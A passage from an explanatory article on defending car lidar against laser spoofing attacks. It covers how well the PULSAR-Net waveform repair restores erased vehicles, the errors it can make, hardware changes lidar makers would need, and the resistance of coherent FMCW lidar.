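With CenterPoint, the best of the three detectors, the repair restored 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased in the parked scenes and 73% in the driving scenes. The driving tests have no attack-free results for comparison because the researchers could not reliably repeat a drive at their test site. Some of the remaining 27% may therefore be vehicles that CenterPoint would have missed even without an attack.

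In the parked scenes, all three detectors scored higher after the repair than without any attack, though PointPillars gained only 0.1 points. Yoshida and colleagues suggest this is because the full waveforms contain extra information. The results cover only four parked scenes of 100 scans each. Consecutive scans of a parked scene are nearly identical, so these 400 scans provide much less evidence than 400 different scenes would.

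### Objects invented and objects lost

PULSAR-Net only removes parts of the recorded signal, so it can't add a car based on its training data. Every point it restores comes from light that reached the sensor. This makes it safer than a network that generates the missing points itself, but it can still make two kinds of error. If it misses an attack pulse, the lidar can register a point where there is no object. If it mistakes a true echo for an attack pulse, it deletes a real point, and the peak search may pick a false one in its place.

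The rear of a large truck might cause the second error, because neighbouring lasers hit the flat surface at almost the same distance and their echoes arrive together, as attack pulses do. The network then has to rely on other clues, such as the attack pulses' greater strength. Yoshida and colleagues don't report results for such surfaces separately. In a simulated test, the network's labels overlapped 91% with the true attack pulses but only 55% with the true echoes.

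False boxes lower the detection scores, so the scores partly account for invented objects. But a score of 63 doesn't measure how often a repaired scan would make a car brake for nothing. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may create false objects and that they did not analyse false objects in driving. They recommend switching the repair on only after a detector has found an attack, and having the vehicle slow down or head for a safe place. This protects normal driving from errors in the repair, but the repair won't run if the detector misses an attack.

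PULSAR-Net also gives an attacker another neural network to deceive. Its training data included irregular pulses, but the researchers did not test an attacker who searches for a pulse pattern that the network mislabels. Such an attacker would have fewer options than a digital attacker, because every receiver measuring at the same moment records the same pattern.

### What lidar makers would have to change

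The frequency test and PULSAR-Net both need data that most lidars discard before output. In the simulations, a scan covered 57,600 directions with 800 time steps each, producing about 46 million values instead of 57,600 points. PULSAR-Net processed 32 such scans per second on a high-end graphics card. That is fast enough for a vehicle, but the card adds cost and power consumption.

Yoshida and colleagues urge manufacturers to provide access to the waveforms. The other requirement, lasers that fire together, is already common. Their paper lists current sensors that measure with 8, 16 or 32 lasers at once, more than the handful PULSAR-Net needed in simulation. Sato and colleagues ask manufacturers to make timing randomisation and fingerprints as strong as possible, so that these also work as security features.

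Dual-domain fingerprinting requires new hardware, because the laser has to send two pulses of different strengths and the receiver has to measure their strength as well as their timing. The prototype limits the extra work by sampling only around the peaks. The part of the receiver that takes these measurements uses 3.1 milliwatts per channel, 60% less than an earlier design without the security check.

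A coherent lidar, also called FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous-wave) lidar, doesn't need to recognise separate pulses. Much like a chirp radar, it mixes the returning light with light from its own laser. Light from an unrelated laser doesn't stay in step with the sensor's own, so it contributes little to the mixed signal. According to the chip paper, coherent lidar is inherently able to reject such light, but its complexity and cost still keep it out of price-sensitive cars.

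This selectivity doesn't block every attack, because a mirror or relay that returns the sensor's own light could preserve the match, as mmSpoof's reflector does with a radar's chirps. The attacker would have to shift or delay the light without spoiling the match, which is probably harder at optical than at radio frequencies.
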